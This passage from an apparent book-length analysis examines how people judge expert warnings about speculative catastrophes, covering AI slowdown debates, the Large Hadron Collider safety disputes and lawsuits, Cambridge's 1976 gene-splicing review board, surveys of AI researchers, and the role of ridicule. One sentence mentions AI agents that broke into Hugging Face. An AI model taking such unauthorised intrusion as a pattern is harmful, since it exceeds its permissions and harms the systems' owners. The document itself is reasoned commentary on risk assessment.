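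Six weeks can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which is what Amodei was measuring, and still give everyone else very little extra time, which is what Lifland was estimating. Lifland's estimate also leaves out Amodei's stated purposes for the delay. If better security keeps a thief from copying the model, the delay may be worthwhile even if it gives everyone else no extra time.

Their deeper disagreement is about how much time people need to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that stopping altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland and his colleagues expect that learning how to make superintelligent systems safe would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so they want to pause AI research as soon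 as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. A domestic law like Amodei's might provide an extra year or two, but no country could provide a decade on its own.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's alternative

Both of these positions assume that the abilities of AI systems largely determine what happens to society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question that assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that slow change in people and organizations will limit the pace of its effects more than the models' abilities will.

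Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies accept the potential and ignore the obstacles, for instance when they predict a century of progress in a few years. More surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and see slower technical progress as the main way to stay safe. Defenders of existing professions and rules tend to make the opposite mistake, recognizing the obstacles but not the potential. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and have founded a research organization to do so.

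Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. An executive may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a skeptic may answer that clinical trials take years no matter how quickly AI invents drugs. They agree with the skeptic about the trials but ask how regulators could speed them up without making them less safe.

They regard aligning models as one defense among several, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Building resilience has an advantage over a plan that depends on a halt, because a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether a criminal or a misaligned system launched it. Resilience would also help with many of the present harms that critics accused the doomsayers of ignoring.

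The position is less persuasive about harms that don't require anyone's cooperation. Regulators have to approve a new drug and doctors have to prescribe it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait for anyone to adopt them. Slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI more reliably than the damage, and may also delay the defenses that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

The debate over recursive self-improvement has often lacked a test that could count against either side, but one has now been proposed. Most evaluations use tasks whose success is easy to check, and AI systems do far better on these than on open-ended work. In this test, leading AI agents therefore carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The plan is to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models. If later agents get their papers past the reviewers,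 forecasts of explosive progress will be harder to dismiss, although hospitals and regulators will still move as slowly as before.

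## Credentials and conflicts of interest

Very few people can check a calculation about white dwarfs or say with authority how a machine more capable than humans would behave. Everyone else, including most officials and judges, has to decide whom to believe. They would naturally ask someone who knows the subject and has nothing to gain, but in these disputes the people who knew most usually did have something to gain.

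### When an expert's word is good evidence

Expert opinion deserves the most weight when the experts know the subject the question is really about, are equally free to answer yes or no, and, if several of them agree, reached their conclusions separately.

People often overlook whether experts who agree reached their conclusions separately. Suppose experts are right four times in five about whether a machine is safe, and a reader who has no idea asks one of them. If the expert says yes, the reader should be 80 per cent confident that it is safe. If three experts who worked separately all say yes, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is more than 98 per cent. But if two of them relied only on the third's report, the reader has only one independent opinion and should stay at 80 per cent.

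The leaders of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed CERN's 2008 safety report on the Large Hadron Collider, as did Britain's Institute of Physics. Such endorsements add little unless someone has redone the work, and few people could. Johnson reports that John Ellis, a CERN theorist who helped write the report, thought even well-educated physicists from other fields might be unable to follow the long paper behind it. Three physicists in Frankfurt did more by publishing some safety arguments of their own, although they had discussed them with one of that paper's authors.

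### Three critics of the Large Hadron Collider

Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the Brookhaven scare, was a retired radiation safety officer. He knew about hazards but was not an expert on black holes, and he relied on other people's physics, such as Unruh's remark that black hole evaporation was an open question. Still, he had asked a good question in 1999, which takes less expertise than answering one. Ellis suggested that Wagner was suing CERN to make money, but Johnson points out that Wagner sought an injunction, not damages.

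Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen had more impressive credentials. He had trained in immunology, become a pioneer of chaos theory, published more than 300 papers and held professorial posts in subjects from chemical engineering to theoretical physics. He calculated how fast a black hole from the collider would grow if it did not evaporate, and concluded that the Earth might last little more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. Giddings and Mangano had ruled out anything shorter than 300,000 years.

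Two major journals rejected Rössler's work, and CERN's safety papers did not cite it. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics to comment on it. Rössler had reinterpreted the Schwarzschild metric, the standard description of space and time around a simple black hole. Nicolai found the argument invalid and self-contradictory. He and a colleague, Domenico Giulini, explained why in two informal documents, which CERN posted on a website about its environmental record.

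Rössler had predicted that an argument from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field" might take years to get a fair hearing. The journals' rejections are weak evidence against him, since good journals turn down most of what they receive. Nicolai and Giulini's reply is much better evidence. They worked on gravity, which was the subject of Rössler's claim, and their careers did not depend on the collider. Anyone who knew the mathematics could also check what they wrote. But CERN chose them, which was a reason to want another opinion.

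Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had worked at a Max Planck institute and had since become a German civil servant, was closer to the subject. In August 2008, seven weeks after Giddings and Mangano released their paper, he posted a polite reply claiming only that "a residual catastrophic risk" remained. He argued that, under a model published in 2002 by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, a black hole might grow quickly inside the Earth, releasing as much energy every second as 12 megatons of TNT, yet leave white dwarfs intact. He also argued that Giddings and Mangano had assumed too large a minimum size for black holes, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. He asked CERN to raise the collider's energy in small steps, not to abandon it.

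Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently and that his scenario was implausible. Plaga denied the inconsistency. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, who knew the model best, gave a more convincing rebuttal. With a colleague, they argued that such black holes would pose no danger at the collider. But Giddings and Mangano had still not answered the point about smaller black holes when Johnson wrote later that year. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had an answer, though their silence doesn't make Plaga right.

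### Physicists as judges of their own machines

Johnson thought a judge would struggle to find an impartial expert, because nearly every expert feared for either their livelihood or their life. Particle physicists had reason to fear for their livelihoods, because many had lost their jobs after Congress canceled a much larger collider in Texas in 1993, with $2 billion already spent. Supporters of that project blamed its cancellation partly on physicists from other fields who had spoken against it.

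Johnson says the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report all worked in its theory division, though *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) counts one of them as an outsider. Mangano worked at CERN, and Giddings had secured a future visiting post there before the two began their paper. Johnson says it would be an enormous scandal if a drug company vouched for its product this way.

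Physicists often reply that they live on the Earth too and love their children. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of knowingly taking a large risk, but not a small one. Few people would give up a career to avoid a risk to themselves as small as that of a fatal shark attack, but Kent argued that the same risk is unacceptable when an experiment imposes it on everyone. A physicist could therefore sensibly accept a risk for himself that the public had good reason to refuse.

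A physicist with private doubts also had little to gain by voicing them. He would look foolish if the collider ran safely, and if his warning stopped the project, his colleagues would blame him for the loss and he could never prove he had been right. The lack of open dissent among particle physicists is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Francesco Calogero, a theorist in Rome, wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had consulted about the Brookhaven collider seemed more concerned with public relations than with objectivity. He thanked several of them without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views.

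CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, told Cartlidge that the safety report had passed peer review, that the committee endorsing it consisted of outside scientists, and that representatives of CERN's 20 member states had to approve its operations. These safeguards were real, but Ellis said in the same article that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that evidence from cosmic rays had settled the question long before. He may well have been right, but reviewers who are sure of the answer in advance are less likely to find a mistake.

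### The lawsuits

Wagner had first sued to stop the Brookhaven collider in May 1999, in California. The court decided it had no authority over a laboratory in New York. A New York court then dismissed a second suit because the California one was still active.

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, filed suit in Hawaii against CERN and several American bodies that had helped pay for or equip the new collider. They argued that the US government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, explains that Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September because the American contribution was not a "major federal action", which the law required. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

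An appeals court also rejected the case, in August 2010. The judges noted that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control the collider. They also reasoned that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury that entitles someone to sue (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). This rule spares courts many foolish cases, but it also keeps out nearly every speculative danger, including any that would kill everyone who could sue afterward.

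A Swiss court dismissed a suit because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined in 2010 to take up a complaint because a general distrust of established physics was not enough to support it. None of these courts ruled on whether the collider was safe.

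American agencies face little outside review of this kind even at home. Johnson notes that regulators often act against a private company over a one in a million chance of killing one person, but that the law lets agencies decide whether their own experiments are safe enough. He wants courts to hear such cases. Judges can't check the physics, but they can ask how settled the theory is, whether the assessors have made mistakes before, and who employs them. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, near Chicago, objected that he would hate to see a project's fate "rest on a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact".

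### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already tested whether lay people could judge a scientific danger. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for gene splicing at P3, the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, warned of incurable diseases and even monsters. On June 23 the city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

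The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but told the council in a letter that this would set the members against one another (Sullivan, 1976). He instead appointed residents with no side to defend. According to Cambridge Day, there were seven, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk, a physician and a scholar of urban development. None had done research in biology.

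The board met twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Its members also visited laboratories and staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. Both men had Nobel Prizes, so the board could not defer to the more eminent side.

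The board decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additional restrictions. For example, the committees overseeing the work had to include laboratory technicians, who were more exposed to accidents than the professors, and everyone doing the research needed safety training (National Library of Medicine). The council voted unanimously to make the recommendations law in February 1977, with even Vellucci in favor.

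Neither the board nor biologists could establish whether a tumor gene in a gut bacterium would ever cause cancer. The board instead judged whether the precautions were adequate, and it could build on the NIH guidelines. Cambridge City Council (1977) adopted those guidelines and any later amendments, so the city still relied on federal experts for most of its rules. Lincoln's worry about silver tongues has some force here, since Cambridge Day says that the scientists who favored the research argued more smoothly. But it adds that the existing data supported them, and Wald, who had lost, praised the board's "sober judgement" in The Harvard Crimson, which is good evidence that the hearing was fair. The board also had months to learn the subject, while an American judge may have to consider a request for an emergency halt ten days after receiving it.

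### A chemist's authority on molecular machines

Richard Smalley was the best-known authority in the dispute over grey goo. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon molecules shaped like soccer balls. When he said that molecules pushed together rarely react as intended, he was drawing on decades of laboratory work, and laypeople were right to take him seriously.

But whether a machine could copy itself was also a question about enzymes, mechanical design and the theory of self-copying systems. One of Smalley's clearest mistakes, his claim that enzymes need water, was about biochemistry. His prize gave him even less authority to claim that nobody would ever succeed, because that claim covered designs no one had yet imagined.

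Drexler's credentials had a different weakness. His MIT doctorate was in molecular nanotechnology, a field he had largely created, so few independent experts could judge him. Both men also had a stake in the outcome. The National Research Council's committee, which left the question open, was a better authority than either because its members came from several disciplines.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

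The most eminent experts in AI disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's systems. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement of May 2023. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not, and the following month he argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto.

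Hinton argues that less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones, and that digital systems have an advantage over people because their copies can pool what they learn. LeCun answers that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by improving it gradually, as they did with jet engines. He has also called language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, a claim that their progress since then has made harder to defend.

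All three men understand neural networks about as well as anyone does, but none has studied a superintelligent system, because no such system exists. LeCun's salary from Meta was a reason to discount his reassurances somewhat, but he kept his opinion after leaving to start his own company. Hinton and Bengio had collaborated for years, and both became alarmed after seeing the same chatbots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

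The public shouldn't ignore a danger because experts disagree about it, though some people conclude that the opposing opinions cancel out. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 1 in 10,000. Someone who trusts them equally should average the two and put it at about 5 per cent. Even someone who thinks the second expert is nine times as likely to be right should put it at about 1 per cent, a hundred times that expert's own figure.

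The same arithmetic could make almost any alarming claim look important, so the weights need to be justified. A reader can give Rössler's estimate almost no weight because specialists found specific errors in it. Nobody has refuted Hinton or LeCun in that way. Their disagreement is therefore a good reason to study the danger, but it is not enough to show that a halt would do more good than harm.

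### Surveys of AI researchers

Three famous men may not represent their field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey of AI researchers. Only 3 per cent of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Yet in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster.

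| | Survey of 2023 | Survey of 2024, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of papers on a preprint site |
| Responses analyzed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Question | How likely is extinction or something similarly bad? | What one thing most worries you? |
| Result | Median of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on wording | 3 per cent named existential risk |

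The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks a 5 per cent chance of extinction is high enough to guard against can still reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 per cent, more than any single category received. Some of those answers described milder worries, and one answer could fall into several categories, so the share worried mainly about losing control of AI is probably between 3 and 12 per cent.

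Wording affected the 2023 survey too. Researchers who were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 per cent. Others, who were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, so the answers are rough impressions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

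People who care about a subject are also more likely to answer a survey about it. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that includes everyone who started, and the analysis covers only about 4 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a rate of 15 per cent for the 2023 survey and describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Most usefully, people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent, which activists flooding the survey can't explain.

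Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts has long focused on existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to stop "speculating on future potential risks" and deal with present ones. Each team asked a question that suited its views. Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field; O'Donovan and colleagues finished collecting answers in July 2024.

Most AI researchers are not experts on the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments persuades people, or perhaps only worried people learn them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

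Professional forecasters offer a partial check on AI experts, because their reputations depend on accuracy and not on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 3 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. The groups are proportionally closer on smaller disasters. In the institute's survey from May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters.

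### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is most informative when the speaker would probably have kept quiet if he had not believed it. Paul Berg lost time and a scientific lead by suspending his experiment. Robert Freitas worked for a company that hoped to build assemblers when he asked for a ban on the most dangerous kind. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and questioned the value of his life's work. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere expert can still be wrong, as Berg later thought he had been.

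Claims that a technology is safe deserve the same scrutiny. Smalley's denial of danger protected his field's funding, and CERN's protected its collider, so each needed stronger arguments than a disinterested critic would have needed. Their interests are a reason to check their reasoning more carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

AI companies are harder to classify because they both warn about AI and build it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by the UCL team behind the O'Donovan survey, notes that many of those sounding the alarm are building the systems. Critics suspect that the companies' warnings serve as advertising, and the warnings may also lead to strict rules that burden small competitors more than large ones. But warnings can bring lawsuits and unwelcome regulation, which most industries try to avoid. O'Donovan and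 colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, which suggests that the usual pressure inside the industry is to reassure the public.

It helps to judge AI companies' claims separately. An executive who says that AI might cause a catastrophe has interests on both sides, so the statement is weak evidence either way. If he adds that careful companies must therefore stay ahead of careless ones, he is recommending what his investors want, and listeners should demand independent support for it. When he says that his own latest model is safe, he is assessing his own project, as CERN did with its collider, and outsiders should check the work.

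Actions that lose a company money or part of its lead are better evidence that its leaders believe their warnings than statements are. So Anthropic's six-week delay, if it was genuine, counts for more than its chief executive's signature on the 2023 statement. Letting outside evaluators see internal records could harm a company even more, because they may publish something embarrassing.

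## Ridicule

People who ridicule a claim treat it as unworthy of a reply, while those who ask what an expert knows or stands to gain are at least taking his claim seriously. Someone who ridicules a warning can dismiss it in less time than it takes to read, without having to say what is wrong with it.

Ridicule is easy to confuse with other ways of rejecting a claim. Suppose an engineer tells a town council that the film on its reservoir might react with algae and produce a poison. A chemist who shows that the film can't react with anything in algae has refuted the warning. If he says that he doubts it but will look at the data, he merely disbelieves it. If he asks whether the council should also ban rain, he is joking, but he is also arguing that the engineer's reasoning would forbid almost anything. If he asks how much of the water the engineer has been drinking, he is only ridiculing. A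 good test is to restate the joke without the humor and see whether a reason is left.

### Four jokes and the arguments inside them

James Watson signed the 1974 letter that asked for a moratorium on some gene splicing, but later ridiculed the moratorium. Distillations reports that he called it "a silly emotional response" and thought himself a "jackass" for signing. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he called critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents". His targets included George Wald, a fellow Nobel laureate.

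Watson did have reasons. At Asilomar he complained, with an obscenity, that nobody could measure the risks. He was right, but this supports neither side until people agree on who has the burden of proof. In 1977 he compared the affair to the rush in the early 1960s to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. This is a poor argument because the war might have come, and a shelter can be a sensible precaution even if it is never needed. Berg made a better case, without insults, in a letter he drafted in February 1978 but never published. He wrote that more than 250 studies using the method had given no indication of harm.

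Mockery of nanobots also varied in quality. Richard Smalley's phrase "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" contained no argument. But in his last letter to Drexler, he joked that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and that molecules are no different. The joke illustrated his serious objection that forcing molecules into contact seldom produces the desired reaction.

In 2008 the physicist Robert Park, who wrote a newsletter that made fun of bad science, compared Walter Wagner to Don Quixote, with the Large Hadron Collider as the windmill and a federal injunction as the lance. Wagner's fellow plaintiff, Luis Sancho, shared a name with Quixote's squire. Park also argued that colliders would not make a dangerous black hole, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years and it was still there. His conclusion was probably right, but the Moon's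 survival was weak evidence for it, since a black hole might pass straight through the Moon. The Brookhaven committee had used the Moon to exclude strangelets, not black holes.

The American comedy program *The Daily Show* covered the lawsuit on April 30, 2009. John Ellis of CERN agreed to appear because the show was influential among younger and better-educated Americans, according to ATLAS e-News' *Comedy news show takes on the LHC* (2009). He told the comedian John Oliver that the collider had a "zero percent chance" of making a black hole that could destroy the Earth. Wagner put the chance of destruction at one in two, reasoning that it would either happen or not. Oliver replied, "I'm not sure that's how probability works, Walter." In *Mathematical Illiteracy* (2009), the security expert Schneier wrote that Wagner's answer might be the stupidest risk assessment he had ever seen.

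Wagner misused a respectable idea, that someone who knows nothing about two outcomes should consider them equally likely. It works for a coin because the two sides are alike. For the collider, the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the possible outcomes are no black hole, a black hole that evaporates, one that grows too slowly to matter and one that destroys the Earth, the same rule gives a 1 in 4 chance of destruction. *The Daily Show on probability theory* (2009), a physicist's blog post, used the exchange to illustrate how hard it is to choose a probability before considering the evidence.

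Oliver's closing joke made the point faster. *The Daily Show does CERN* (Banks, 2009) describes the two men sitting in a bunker, where Oliver suggests that if they are the last people left they should try to breed, since "there is a 50% chance it might work". The joke soundly refutes Wagner's figure, because a rule that gives two men even odds of conceiving a child must be wrong. But the danger did not depend on that figure, and critics such as Rainer Plaga had made more careful arguments that would have been much harder to mock in six minutes. The show also teased CERN, with Oliver asking a physicist who had called the place "perfectly safe" why they were wearing hard hats.

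Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known joke about the dangers of AI. He said in an interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonize Mars in hundreds of years, and overpopulation might then be a serious problem, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but admitted he didn't know.

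The joke that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars contains an argument, which was fair if the danger really was centuries off. But someone who doesn't know when a danger will arrive can't rule out that it is only decades away. The comparison also assumes that the danger would build up slowly and visibly, as overpopulation does, whereas people who worry about AI fear that the warning signs will come too late. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

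Ng later shortened the joke. In March 2016 he told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Anyone who heard only that sentence missed most of the reasons behind it. In the same talk he warned that robots would take people's jobs.

### The reputation trap

Jokes like these probably did Wagner little harm, because he had no standing among physicists to lose. They may have mattered more to scientists who never spoke up, through what Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls a reputation trap. Scientists depend on colleagues to hire them, fund them and review their papers. Once respectable people treat a claim as a joke, a scientist who even looks into it risks being ridiculed too. Most therefore stay away, which leaves the claim to people with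 no reputation to protect. Their low standing then seems to confirm that the claim was ridiculous, and they can't correct that impression with evidence because few people will look at it.

Fear of ridicule can mislead the public about who takes a danger seriously. Suppose 90 respected scientists and 10 cranks privately think that a danger deserves study. If fear of mockery silences nine in ten of the scientists and none of the cranks, the public hears from 9 scientists and 10 cranks. Anyone who judges the idea by its defenders will conclude that most of the people who take it seriously are cranks.

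However, scientists would be about as quiet in public if hardly any of them had believed the claim. Anonymous surveys can help distinguish fear from disbelief, because respondents risk little by answering honestly.

Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a news conference that they had seen signs of nuclear fusion in pieces of palladium filled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Most of the many groups that tried to reproduce their results failed. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) write in *Gatekeeping* that within months the prevailing view had turned strongly negative, and that scientists came to regard the claims as disreputable as well as false. Price objects to treating the claims as disreputable, because a failed replication can justify only a provisional rejection, and later experiments that seem to succeed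 ought to interest people. Yet two senior Swedish physicists who proposed a mechanism in 2015 said that a journal had declined even to have their paper reviewed.

Critics had a better reason to doubt cold fusion than Price allowed in his 2015 essay. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that such fusion should produce, and argued that this alone put the claim in strong doubt. A physicist who knows this can decline to read the next cold fusion paper even if he isn't worried about his reputation.

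Price also backed the wrong inventor. His essay described a dinner bet with a friend over Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. Price did not call the evidence conclusive, but he thought fraud and measurement error were looking less and less likely. Rossi's American backer later said that it had tried for more than three years to substantiate his results, without success. The scientists who ignored Rossi seem to have missed nothing, so the case is a better example of how a reputation trap works than of the harm it can do.

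A better example of the harm is the slow acceptance of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. They eventually won a Nobel Prize, but Price presumes that patients would have had better treatment sooner if other scientists had listened earlier. In most of science such delays are tolerable, because good ideas tend to win in the end. Price worries that there may not be time for such a delay when the idea is a warning of catastrophe.

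Ridicule of one claim can also discredit related claims. When the Prince of Wales, now King Charles, raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, newspapers reported that he feared "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots devour the planet. When he wrote an article the following year to discuss more ordinary risks, he first had to say that he had never used the phrase and did not believe the scenario would happen.

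Price has tried to use reputation to get people out of the trap. In 2012, while planning a research center at Cambridge on risks to human survival, he remarked to the astronomer Martin Rees that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided to counter that impression with the reputations of the university and their supporters. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction from AI probably worked similarly. After Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, a young researcher could raise the subject with less fear of looking eccentric.

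### When a claim deserves no more attention

The usual defense of ridicule is that attention is scarce. Price acknowledges that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. If a physicist receives 200 homemade theories a year, and each takes two days to check properly, checking them all would take 400 days. He has to reject most of them based on quick signs, such as an obvious error on the first page.

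Some ridiculed claims have already been investigated. In Asymptotia's *Law Vs Law*, a physicist dismissed the suit against the Large Hadron Collider as "silly, alarmist nonsense". The astronomer Phil Plait agreed in the comments, but he thought the claims had been worth investigating, and that physicists had done so and found no cause for concern. On this view, a serious warning deserves one proper answer, which people can then point to instead of repeating.

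Limited time is a good reason to ignore a claim, but not to mock it. A physicist who throws a letter away deprives its writer of one reader, while one who jokes about it publicly may also put off colleagues who had time to read it. A better argument for mockery is that false alarms frighten people, and a joke reaches many who would never open a safety report. This reasonably defends Ellis's appearance on television, since CERN had already published its answer. But people who are wrong can joke just as easily, as makers of chlorofluorocarbons did when they scoffed at the warning about ozone.

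The size of the possible harm also matters, since even a very unlikely catastrophe can justify two weeks of a specialist's time. But anyone can invent a catastrophe, so the specialist should first ask for a specific mechanism, then investigate if there is one and nobody has answered the warning.

### Experiments on whether mockery persuades

Psychologists have studied ridicule mainly as a remedy for conspiracy theories. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 Hungarians from an internet panel in late 2014. Everyone listened to a four-and-a-half-minute recording that blamed Hungary's troubles on Jews, bankers and the European Union, then rated their agreement with eight statements on these themes.

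Next, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four further recordings of about three to three and a half minutes. One used facts and figures to point out flaws in the theory. Another mocked its believers, for example by mentioning people who believe in lizard men. A third asked for sympathy for the people the theory blamed, and the last was a weather forecast. Participants then rated the statements again. The researchers dropped 104 people who had not listened to the end, leaving 709.

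| Second recording | Fall in belief after listening, in standard deviations | Difference from the weather group afterward, in standard deviations | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational argument | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1.1% |
| Ridicule | 0.11 | 0.20 | 5.9% |
| Sympathy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Weather forecast | About 0 | – | – |

Ridicule and rational argument each lowered belief by roughly three points on a scale from 8 to 88. The difference between the ridicule group and the weather group narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. But belief in the ridicule group fell clearly in the before-and-after comparison, which is more sensitive because it compares each person with himself. Ridicule probably had a small effect, and the experiment gives little reason to think it worked better or worse than argument.

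The mocking recording also addressed the same logical flaws as the rational one, so some of its effect may have come from the argument in the jokes. Orosz and colleagues measured only the immediate effect, so nobody knows whether it lasted a week. They also excluded people who stopped listening, which could have hidden a backlash if offended believers switched off the mocking recording. That seems unlikely to have mattered much, because the four groups ended up similar in size, with between 172 and 186 people each.

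Other research gives ridicule less support. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, an interview study of former conspiracy believers, suggests that mockery is ineffective and may make people defensive. The study relies on former believers' memories, so it can't show how mockery affects people who never change their minds. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that most methods of reducing such beliefs had small effects at best. Some of the better results, between 0.3 and 0.56 standard deviations, came from preparing people in advance to resist persuasion.

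We can learn little about speculative dangers from these studies. The Hungarian theory was false, so the experiment can't show whether mockery would have lowered belief in a true claim just as much. The researchers also measured what listeners believed, whereas a reputation trap depends on whether informed people dare to speak. Testing for such a trap would require offering scientists a ridiculed topic and an ordinary one, with equally good evidence for both, and seeing which they agreed to work on.

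### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Asteroids are a natural hazard, but they provide a well-documented case of ridicule that ended. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, estimates that an object more than a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. Because a large impact could kill so many people, the average is hundreds of deaths a year. An astronomer at Harvard had written about the danger as early as 1941, and astronomers had reliable estimates of the number of such objects by 1990.

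Officials laughed at the danger of asteroid impacts. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object program, recalled a "giggle factor" in a passage in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). People would ask him when the last impact was. After Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists made fun of him, and he reportedly became angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. Chapman, an astronomer, thinks the giggle factor was one reason NASA wanted little to do with the subject.

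Some of the jokes had a point. In 1992 Edward Teller and other weapons scientists met at Los Alamos to discuss how to deflect asteroids, and kept the press out. Many of their plans were for shooting down small objects that would have burned up harmlessly in the air. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!", implying that Cold War weapons designers were looking for a new enemy. The suspicion was reasonable, but it had no bearing on how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

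Congress acted despite ridicule. In 1990 a House committee, at the request of Congressman George Brown, directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. At a 1993 hearing, Brown himself raised the obvious objection: "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid" (speech reprinted in Morrison 1999, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*). NASA did the studies but printed few copies and issued no press release.

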